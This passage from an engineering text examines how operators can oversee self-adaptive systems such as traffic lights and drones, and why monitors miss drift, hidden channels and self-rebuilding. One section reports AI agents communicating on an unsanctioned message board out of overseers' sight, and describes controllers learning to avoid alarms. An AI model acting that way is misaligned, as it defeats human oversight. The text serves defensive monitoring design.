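Once the operator understands the problem, the system has to offer a way to act on it. The possible levers differ in speed and in how much the operator needs to know:

| Lever | Example in the town | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change a goal | Give buses more weight | Indirect, and slow if controllers have to learn new plans |
| Set a constraint | No red phase longer than two minutes | Prevents only what somebody thought to forbid |
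| Approve actions | Confirm each new signal plan | Impossible at 400 changes an hour |
| Override | Load a special plan after a football match | Takes detailed knowledge, and the controller may undo it |
| Stop adaptation | Return all lights to a fixed plan | Also stops the adaptation that was working |

The system model described at the start provides only the first of these, while Cleland-Huang and colleagues' drones provide several others. Suppose a drone searching a river detects a victim and could drop a flotation device. In one design, it waits for a person to order the drop. In another, it decides to make the drop, and a person can cancel. Cleland-Huang and colleagues prefer a joint decision, because the drone may not know that a rescue boat is about to arrive and that the device would get in the boat's way.

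Human approval works better if the system requests it only when its confidence is low. When a drone detects a possible person but the detection has low reliability, it alerts the operator, who watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting. If the operator doesn't answer within a set time, the software logs the failure and the drone decides autonomously. Letting the drone decide is sensible when a swimmer may be drowning. At a traffic light, the safer default would usually be to keep the old plan, since otherwise changes would take effect without review whenever the operator is away.

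After a human overrides a machine, the machine can repeat the behavior that the human corrected. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone that flies close to a river to get better images. Sunlight reflected from the water disturbs its sensors, and a safety function starts to land it. The operator orders it to climb, but when its autonomy resumes, it returns to the river and the cycle starts again. They compare this to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which automatic software kept pushing the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The machine tends to prevail in such conflicts because it acts faster. As a simple remedy, Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest detecting the cycle and restricting the machine's autonomy until the human restores it.

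In a town, an operator might lengthen a green light by hand, and the controller might then shorten it again at its next update. An override should therefore stay in force until the operator ends it or an announced time limit expires.

### A corridor of correct states

Unlike the other means of intervention, constraints work without anyone watching. Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues argue that people may not accept self-adaptive systems in safety-critical uses unless engineers can guarantee how the systems will behave. *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) describes a formal method for giving such guarantees, the *restore-invariant approach*.

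Engineers write a logical condition, the *invariant*, that is true in exactly those states where the system can do its job. These states form the corridor. Within the corridor, the system can organise itself in any way. If a failure takes it outside the corridor, it has to reconfigure itself until the invariant is true again.

Their main example is a production line in which machines pass workpieces to each other. One part of the invariant requires that every machine has the tools for its task. Another requires that if machine A passes its work to machine B, B is set to receive it from A. If the third machine's drill breaks, the invariant becomes false, and that machine adds neighbours to a group until the group includes one that can drill. The fourth machine can, so the two swap tasks. The second and fifth machines adjust their connections, and the rest of the line keeps running.

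The method that searches for a new configuration may be a genetic algorithm or a neural network, which can produce wrong answers and is hard to verify. Nafz and colleagues therefore verify a much shorter program, the *result checker*, which tests each proposed configuration against the invariant and passes on only the valid ones. In the stadium example, a controller could test its unusual plans freely in the simulator, while a checker made sure that none of them left an approach road without a green light.

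The formal requirement for reconfiguration is

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ)).

Whenever the invariant INV is false, eventually either it becomes true again or Θ holds. Engineers choose what Θ means. In the strictest version, Θ is never true, so recovery must always succeed. In the weakest, Θ means that the algorithm reported finding no solution.

Engineers then need two proofs. One shows that the working part of the system behaves as intended if reconfiguration meets this requirement, and the other shows that reconfiguration does meet it. Splitting the task this way lets engineers replace the search algorithm without repeating the first proof.

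The guarantee has limits that matter to an operator. With the weakest Θ, a search that fails every time still meets the requirement, so the checker can reject bad configurations but can't ensure that the search finds a good one. "Sooner or later" also sets no deadline. While the system is outside the corridor, correct behaviour is not guaranteed, so a fault that is dangerous within seconds needs separate protection.

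Nafz and colleagues also prove that repairing one group of machines restores the whole system, but only if nothing outside the group fails during the repair. Failures at opposite ends of a line can lead to two separate repairs, and if two groups meet, they merge. The number of failures a system can survive depends on its spare capacity, which engineers can analyse in advance.

Like the thresholds of the acceptance space, the invariant covers only what somebody thought to include. Adding a condition later changes what the checker has to test, so engineers would have to repeat at least part of the proof. The approach therefore suits a few lasting rules better than an operator's wishes at a given moment.

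### Requirements as executable checks

Every component can meet its own condition while the system as a whole fails. Suppose a bus waits 50 seconds at each of six intersections. Each wait is within a limit of 60 seconds, but the bus has lost five minutes in total. An operator who wants to limit the total to four minutes needs a check on the whole journey.

Krasnovsky proposes writing such requirements as code and evaluating them while the system adapts. The test application was a demonstration website for a veterinary clinic, with pages that show a pet owner's details and visit history. Each of two servers had a *circuit breaker*, a software switch that stops calls to another service after repeated failures. In the experiment, one breaker stayed open and kept blocking calls after the fault that triggered it was gone. Its server, which handled 1% of requests, then delivered pages without the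 visit history, although every service was working and every page counted as a success.

Whether this is a failure depends on the requirement. For *N* requests, of which *D* reach a breaker and *S* obtain the history, the share that meets the requirement is

[*S* + (*D* − *S*) · *A*] / *N*,

where *A* is 1 if a page without the history is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. With *N* = *D* = 6,000 and *S* = 5,940, the result is 100% in the first case and 99% in the second, against a target of 99.5%. The same local adaptation therefore meets one requirement and violates the other.

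The software also correctly identified which breaker was suppressing which call in all 20 runs with an open breaker, and it reported no change in 20 runs without one. By Krasnovsky's 95% intervals, the true success rate could be as low as 83% and the false-alarm rate as high as 17%, because there were so few runs. A model that assumed the breakers were closed put the history requirement at 100% and so missed the violation.

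When the evidence fitted two explanations or none, the software returned "UNASSESSABLE" instead of a number. It also did not name a cause when Krasnovsky kept only 1% of the detailed request records, whereas 10% was enough for every run. Knowing that the evidence is inconclusive is more useful to an operator than a misleading number.

Like the explicit rules for drones, the check shows the operator what is wrong but takes expert knowledge, because somebody has to write the requirement and describe how breakers work. A model that engineers maintained by hand was just as accurate, and Krasnovsky notes that a monitor inspecting the pages could measure the missing histories directly. The experiment covered one website, one type of breaker and one affected connection. It didn't test whether the result helps people or controllers make better decisions.

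### People who rarely have to act

All five levers depend on an operator who is ready to use them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether operators would be ready in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the unusual situations that are hardest to handle. Between emergencies, the operator has to watch for rare faults, but people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Manual skills also fade without use, so the person who takes over may be out of practice when the task is most difficult.

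In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with poorer *situation awareness*, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control people had kept, and the most likely reason for it was that they had become passive recipients of information. A display with more metrics would not by itself solve this problem, because the operator would still only be watching.

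Cleland-Huang and colleagues respond by adding the human to each step of the monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop. The software collects data on the drones and on the operator's workload and response times. One display shows what each drone is doing, because a still picture is out of date within seconds. Buttons are active only when the drone can carry out the command, so operators don't waste time requesting video from a drone that has switched off its camera to save power.

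The most important alerts always appear on the screen. The others have priorities from 1 to 5 and appear only if there is room. The software can also change the type and frequency of alerts when the operator's responses slow down. This protects an overloaded operator, but it can also hold back alerts during a crisis, when responses slow down because a lot is happening. The operator should at least be able to see that the software is holding alerts back.

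These worked examples come from one drone project, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues say the examples may not apply to other fields. They do not show that operators perform better with these aids, nor do they address Bainbridge's point about practice. A town could address that point by letting operators rehearse road closures and overrides in the traffic simulator its controllers already use, or by having operators occasionally run a few intersections by hand.

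### The case for leaving understanding to software

If people monitor badly, react slowly and could not read 400 changes an hour, designers might conclude that they should stop trying to keep people informed. *Losing control* (2016), a paper from Lancaster University, argues for software that assembles itself from parts it discovers, monitors its own health and surroundings, and learns which assembly works best. It notes that existing approaches rely heavily on models, policies and processes that people define, and proposes placing the burden of understanding "entirely into the hands of software itself".

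The paper supports this with a web server built in the proposed way. Different assemblies worked best under different conditions, and the server learned which to use while running, from general measurements and without anyone labelling the right answers. This is evidence against the view that engineers must understand every configuration in advance. Human-written policies can also be wrong or out of date, and a town that insisted on understanding every signal plan would lose most of the benefit of adaptation.

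The argument is strongest where the goal is easy to measure and mistakes do little harm. A web server can briefly try a poor assembly and drop it, causing some slow responses. The argument is much weaker where the measure leaves out something people care about. If a town's traffic lights learn to minimise the average delay of cars, they may start to keep pedestrians waiting longer because this improves the score. Further learning would then reinforce this behaviour, and a person would have to notice that the goal was wrong.

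## What monitoring misses as systems gain autonomy

To notice that a goal is wrong, a person needs monitoring that still works after the controllers have learned for months, replaced some of their own parts or found new ways to affect each other. The runtime metrics depend on assumptions that suit forty traffic lights with four settings each. They assume that outsiders can read a short list of settings, that normal behaviour stays roughly the same, that the goals are fixed, and that the observer sees every relevant channel and can handle enough detail, fast enough, to keep up. Autonomy makes all of these assumptions less likely to hold, though most of the resulting problems have at least a partial remedy.

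### Controllers with too many settings to watch

An intersection's signal plan consists of four numbers. If a neural network chooses the plan, learning changes the numbers inside the network. Even a tiny network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and four outputs has 5,764 of these numbers, and larger ones have millions.

Goller advises monitoring the settings separately when configurations are long, but this produces too many false signals in large systems. If a monitor wrongly flags each setting once in 10,000 steps, a network with a million settings produces about 100 false signals at every step. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt* leaves open how its divergence measure behaves with very many settings, and adds that the self-adaptation mechanism may also reach its limits there. But neural networks now routinely learn with millions of settings, so that possible limit offers little reassurance.

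The numbers inside a network are also poor evidence of what it does. Swapping two units in the first layer of the tiny network, together with their connections, changes 170 numbers, but the network still chooses the same signal plans. Conversely, a network that has stopped learning can choose a new plan every few minutes because the traffic changes, and a monitor that reads only its internal numbers will record no adaptation.

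The best response is to monitor what the controller does. Goller notes that when the control mechanism changes a set of rules, the observer can treat either the rules or their current output as the configuration. For an intersection, the output is still four numbers, however complicated the controller is.

Monitoring only a controller's output may detect a fault late. If a traffic controller learns a bad response to snow in July, its output won't show this until it snows. Engineers could find out earlier by running the controller in a simulator every night on the same thousand recorded traffic situations and comparing its plans with those of the night before. Because the traffic is identical, any difference comes from the controller. This test covers only the recorded situations, but they can include snow.

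Operators also can't read a configuration if the readings don't arrive. Goller leaves open how to handle subsystems that respond late, or data that are corrupted or missing. Repeating the last value is an obvious stopgap, but it makes a light that has stopped reporting look perfectly stable. If a cable fault cuts off ten of the forty lights, the town may even appear calmer in the metrics. The operator should see the number of missing readings next to every metric.

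### A baseline that moves

What is normal for a system changes as it learns, so Goller compares the present with the recent past. The automatic alarm does this too, signalling when a reading is too many standard deviations from a moving mean. In the trial with the birds, the window held 30 readings and the threshold was 5 standard deviations. This alarm can detect a sudden jump but not a steady drift, however far the drift goes.

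Suppose a metric rises by a fixed amount *a* at every step, without any noise, and the window holds the previous 30 readings. They lie *a*, 2*a* and so on up to 30*a* below the new reading, so their mean lies 15.5*a* below it. Their standard deviation is *a*√((30² − 1)/12), or about 8.66*a*. The distance of the new reading from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

15.5*a* / 8.66*a* ≈ 1.79.

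The score does not depend on the slope of the drift. A metric that climbs by 0.001 per step and one that climbs by 10 per step both score 1.79 for as long as the drift lasts, or 1.68 if the window includes the newest reading.

Changing the window length doesn't help. For *n* readings, the score is √3 · √((*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1)), which is 3 for two readings and falls towards 1.73 as the window grows, so it never reaches 5. Goller's other two trials used windows of 5 and 15 readings, for which a steady drift scores 2.12 and 1.85. Their lowest thresholds were 3 and 3.33, so those detectors would have missed it too. A threshold of 1.7 would catch the drift, but with normally distributed noise it would also flag about 9% of ordinary readings.

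Without noise, a drift is detectable when it begins, because the window then contains mostly old, level readings. But suppose the metric is noisy and starts to rise at every step by one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation, which is fast. The score then peaks at roughly 3.4 after six steps and falls towards 1.8.

Traffic lights that learn to favour cars over pedestrians could produce this kind of drift. If the average wait for pedestrians grows by one second a day, it will be a minute and a half longer after three months, even though no single day will have looked unusual compared with the month before it.

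### Distance from a kept reference

In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how systems under pressure from costs and workload can slide towards unacceptable operation through a series of adaptations that each succeed locally. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a way to measure such a slide in running software.

The observer records how work is distributed over components or types of work, as shares that add up to 1, and records the total separately. It then converts the shares into logarithms of ratios, a scale on which a rise from 1% to 2% is much larger than a rise from 50% to 51%. The difference between the current state and a fixed reference state on this scale is the *accumulated displacement*. For the drifting metric above, comparison with a fixed reference would give 500*a* after 500 steps, while the moving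 window still gives 1.79.

Finally, the observer compares the state with limits that engineers have declared. It calculates which limit the system would reach first if it kept moving in its latest direction, and how much further it would have to move to get there. It does not predict when the system will reach that limit.

Krasnovsky tested this on software that repeats failed calls to other services. A retry can make a failed call succeed, but it also adds work, so engineers may limit the share of attempts that are retries. In two of the runs, a catalogue service made 100 first attempts and 20 retries within ten seconds, a share of 16.7% against a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to this level in one run and had just risen to it in the other, so an operator who saw only the current value couldn't have told the two runs apart.

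Krasnovsky then lowered the limit for the second of these runs to 20% and repeated the calculation with the same data. The distance to the limit fell from 1.39 to 0.19. Because the observer stores the limits separately from the measurements, an operator can see that the drop came from a stricter rule and not from worse behaviour by the software.

A separate experiment tested gradual drift. In 250 runs, processor time shifted slowly between 11 components, and each run had a matching control run without the shift. The detector compared the system with a stored reference and gave recent deviations more weight than older ones. It detected the shift in all 250 runs, on average 50 seconds earlier with log-ratios than with plain shares. It gave false signals in 9 of the control runs with log-ratios and in 6 with plain shares. With a slightly stricter threshold, both versions had 6 false signals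 and the lead shrank to 39 seconds, but Krasnovsky chose that threshold after seeing the control runs.

An observer with a long enough memory can therefore detect drift even when the baseline moves. It is less certain how much the declared limits add. The processor-time experiment didn't use any, and the retry experiment relied on scripted faults and on limits that Krasnovsky has not yet connected to actual service failures. The direction of movement was also available in only 119 of 181 reports, partly because a share of zero has no logarithm.

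Displacement alone would be a bad alarm for a town's traffic lights, because lights that learn anything useful will move away from last year's behaviour. It has to be judged against the limits. The reference can also go out of date, for example when a new bypass changes the traffic pattern, and someone has to decide when to replace it. Each replacement resets the displacement to zero, so the town should also keep the old references.

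### Systems that rebuild themselves

Relying on a fixed reference and declared limits still assumes that the operator's goals stay the same and that somebody knows what the system consists of. Two research visions drop one or both of these assumptions.

Goller and Tomforde describe *lifelike computing systems*, which borrow principles from living things so that they can change autonomously and take on new tasks. Such a system could even replace its target function at runtime, and it could reverse decisions that designers now make in advance. Goller and Tomforde concede that nobody has an exact definition yet, but they list several properties that an observer would need to measure, such as how well a system fits its "niche", how freely it can convert itself and how it behaves towards other systems.

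In *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems*, Weyns, Bäck and colleagues (2022) note that a self-adaptive system copes only with changes its builders anticipated, and that people have to write and install new software for everything else. A *self-evolving* system would do most of this itself. When it detected an anomaly or received a new goal, an "evolutionary learning engine" would search online warehouses for suitable software modules, each with a data sheet and instructions for use. The engine would then try out different architectures in an isolated copy of the system, score them and install the best one.

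In one example from Weyns and colleagues, the lenses of a city's traffic cameras get dirty, and the engine installs a module to remove noise from the images. In another, an operator adds the goal of reducing pollution, and the engine finds software for pollution sensors and extends the system to use them. A person still supplies the purpose here, and Weyns and colleagues want people to be able to set boundaries where goals are critical. Their self-evolving systems mainly change their own structure, whereas lifelike systems might also change their purpose. The article describes a vision and contains no working system.

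Both kinds of change would disrupt the metrics. If a new module gives every intersection a fifth setting, the configurations before and after the change have different lengths, and the divergence between them is undefined. In Krasnovsky's retry experiment, some components split, merged or replaced each other. An observer that kept the original list of components could assess only 129 of 362 cases and misjudged compliance with the limit in 48 of them. An observer with an up-to-date record of these changes assessed 304 cases, all correctly. People supplied that record in the experiment, but a system that rebuilds itself would have to write its own, and the operator would depend on the record's accuracy.

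Automatic repair can also hide a problem from the people who could fix its cause. Once the noise-removal module is working, the images look fine and the anomaly disappears from the metrics, but the lenses are still dirty. The operator therefore needs a log of every rebuild and what triggered it, even when the result is good.

A change of purpose is harder to deal with. A system that revises its own utility function can report a rising score while the town gets worse by the original function. The operator's best protection is a separate scorecard that keeps calculating the original utility, and a few other quantities such as pedestrian waiting times, from measurements the system can't alter. The operator can then see a conflict between the new purpose and the old one, though not why the purpose changed.

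### A metric for moving to a new task

Goller and Tomforde offer one finished metric for lifelike systems, *transferability*. They reason that a system that depends little on its surroundings should be easier to move to new ones. Bacteria, for example, can mostly reproduce by themselves, while viruses need a host.

At each step, the observer calculates the entropy-based complexity of the environment and of the system's configurations. It then takes the correlation of the two over the last 40 steps:

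*T* = 1 − |corr(*C* of the environment, *C* of the configurations)|.

*T* is 0 if the two complexities always rise and fall together, or always in opposite directions, and 1 if their correlation is zero.

In a traffic simulation, the environment was the number of cars waiting in each lane and the configurations were the lengths of the red phases. The average *T* was 0.81, compared with 0.43 for simulated flocking birds and 0.41 for the Game of Life. Neither of those two systems has a real environment, so the metric in effect related them to themselves. Goller and Tomforde conclude that the traffic system is "fairly transferable", perhaps to flows of liquids, gases or data packets.

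The experiment didn't transfer any system to another task, so it can't show whether a high *T* predicts success. There is also reason to doubt that it does, because a controller that ignores the traffic and picks its red phases at random has a *T* close to 1, although it would be useless both on the road and in a water network. Chance correlations keep the measured value below 1. For two unrelated series of 40 independent values, *T* averages about 0.87, and it is lower if the values change smoothly. The traffic system's 0.81 is therefore not far from what a random controller would score.

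Goller and Tomforde write that the traffic system "mostly reacts to the environment". That would usually produce a high correlation between the two, but a delay can lower it. If the red phases follow the queues exactly but ten steps later, the correlation at the same step may be close to zero. So a high *T* doesn't prove that the system is independent of its environment.

A direct test would be more convincing. Engineers could let a controller learn on one road network, move it to another and measure how much utility it loses and how quickly it recovers. They would also have to check whether the old alarm thresholds still work after the move.

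### Channels that nobody watches

The message-based measure of self-organisation requires an observer who sees every message. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes about 1,200 AI agents that communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A monitor limited to approved channels could have missed all of this contact.

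Subsystems can influence each other through anything that one can change and another can read, such as a shared database, a log file or, in traffic control, the traffic itself. Two traffic controllers that store their forecasts in the same database may learn to respond to each other's entries without exchanging messages. Engineers can remove some of these channels by giving each subsystem its own storage, but controllers at intersections that share a road can still influence each other through the traffic.

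The alternative is to test each pair of subsystems for mutual influence. This requires no list of channels, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A town with forty intersections has 780 pairs, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about eight unrelated pairs. With 1,200 subsystems, there are 719,400 pairs, and the same test will flag about 7,200 unrelated ones. Stricter tests produce fewer false positives but miss weak links.

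A monitoring system can also lose its value because the controllers learn from it. The museum intruder deliberately chose camera movements that cancelled out in one metric, but a learning controller could learn similar behaviour without any intention to deceive. If the town counts alarms against a controller's score, the controller will learn to favour plans that raise no alarm, including harmful plans that happen not to affect the metrics. Engineers should therefore keep at least some metrics out of the feedback that the controllers learn from.

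### Enough responses for every disturbance

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a limit on all control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then a controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below

number of disturbances / number of responses.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the variety of outcomes, measured in bits, is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. For a given set of disturbances, only a greater variety of responses can lower this minimum.

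For example, an operator has two special plans, A and B, for the closure of one of four roads. Each plan moves the queue to a different place:

| Closed road | Queue under plan A | Queue under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| North | north | east |
| East | east | north |
| South | south | west |
| West | west | south |

The operator can keep the queue in the north or the south by choosing plans A, B, A and B for the four closures. With only two plans, no operator can limit the queue to fewer than two places. If only the north has room for a queue, the operator needs four plans, one for each closure.

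The law also applies to what the operator knows. An alarm that is either on or off distinguishes two situations, so an operator with no other information can have at most two responses. Eight on/off metrics could form 256 patterns, though fewer will occur in practice because the metrics share the same data.

The law doesn't always prevent one person from controlling forty intersections with 800 bits of settings. It applies only when different disturbances have different outcomes under the same response. A switch that returns all lights to a safe fixed plan breaks this condition, because it leads to much the same acceptable result after many different faults. The operator also needs only a good enough outcome, not an exact one. In normal operation, the controllers supply most of the variety and the operator only sets their goal. The limit matters most when the controllers themselves are faulty,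 because the operator then can't count on their responses.

The observer has to be fast enough as well as rich enough. The repeated clustering used to calculate configuration variability takes about 1,100 distance calculations per pass with forty subsystems and about 500 billion with a million. Goller leaves the computing time for such large systems to future work and suggests investigating whether the framework can work region by region. That would also suit problems limited to one region, but it might miss an event that changes a few subsystems in every region.

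Configuration coherence remains practical even for a million subsystems. Goller states that the computation required grows with the square of the number of subsystems, but coherence is based on a variance, which a computer can calculate in a single pass through the data. An operator could therefore use coherence for the whole system and apply slower metrics to one region at a time.

### Properties that no record can settle

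Even with perfect data and unlimited speed, an observer could not answer some questions. *Runtime verification*, which checks a running system against a formally stated property, has to work from a finite record, and the verdicts it can reach depend on the property.

A single violation refutes the property "two crossing streams never have a green light at the same time", but no record can confirm that it will hold in the future. The property "the lights will switch to the fixed plan at some point" can be confirmed as soon as the lights switch, but no amount of waiting can refute it. No finite record can confirm or refute "every pedestrian who presses the button eventually gets a green light", because somebody who has waited for an hour might still get a green light in the next minute, and after a million successful requests the next pedestrian might wait forever.

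Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks made this distinction precise in 2006. A property is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would prove it true or false. The pedestrian's green light fails this test, and so does Nafz and colleagues' requirement for systems that have left their corridor of correct states, because neither sets a deadline. Engineers can prove that a design meets this requirement, but an operator can't confirm or refute it by watching the system, unless the engineers have defined it so weakly that it is always true.

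The practical solution is to add a deadline. "Every pedestrian gets a green light within two minutes" is false as soon as someone has waited 121 seconds. This property is stricter than the one without a deadline, and somebody has to choose the time limit, but it is closer to what the operator wants.

A record of one run can't show that intersection A is isolated from intersection B, even if the requirement has a deadline. Isolation means that A has no influence on B, which depends on what B would have done if A had behaved differently, and the record contains only what B did. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider (2010) called such properties *hyperproperties*, because checking them means comparing several runs. Engineers can make the comparison in a simulator by repeating a morning with the same traffic and random choices but a different setting at A. If B then acts differently, A has influenced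 it, but if B acts the same, the result covers only the settings they tried.

Past behaviour is also a limited guide to what a controller will do next. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite experiment on a machine whose interior is hidden, another machine would produce the same outputs during the experiment but behave differently afterwards. For example, a traffic controller might contain a rule that applies only after 1,000 days of operation, and no test in the first 999 days would reveal it.

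If testers know an upper limit on the number of internal states, a long enough experiment can rule this out under suitable conditions. With a realistic controller, the experiment may take far too long to run, and a system that keeps adding modules to itself has no fixed limit. Engineers can restore a limit by capping the system's size, and then repeat their tests after each rebuild. A result checker like the one Nafz and colleagues describe would also keep working, because it checks each plan regardless of how the controller produced it.
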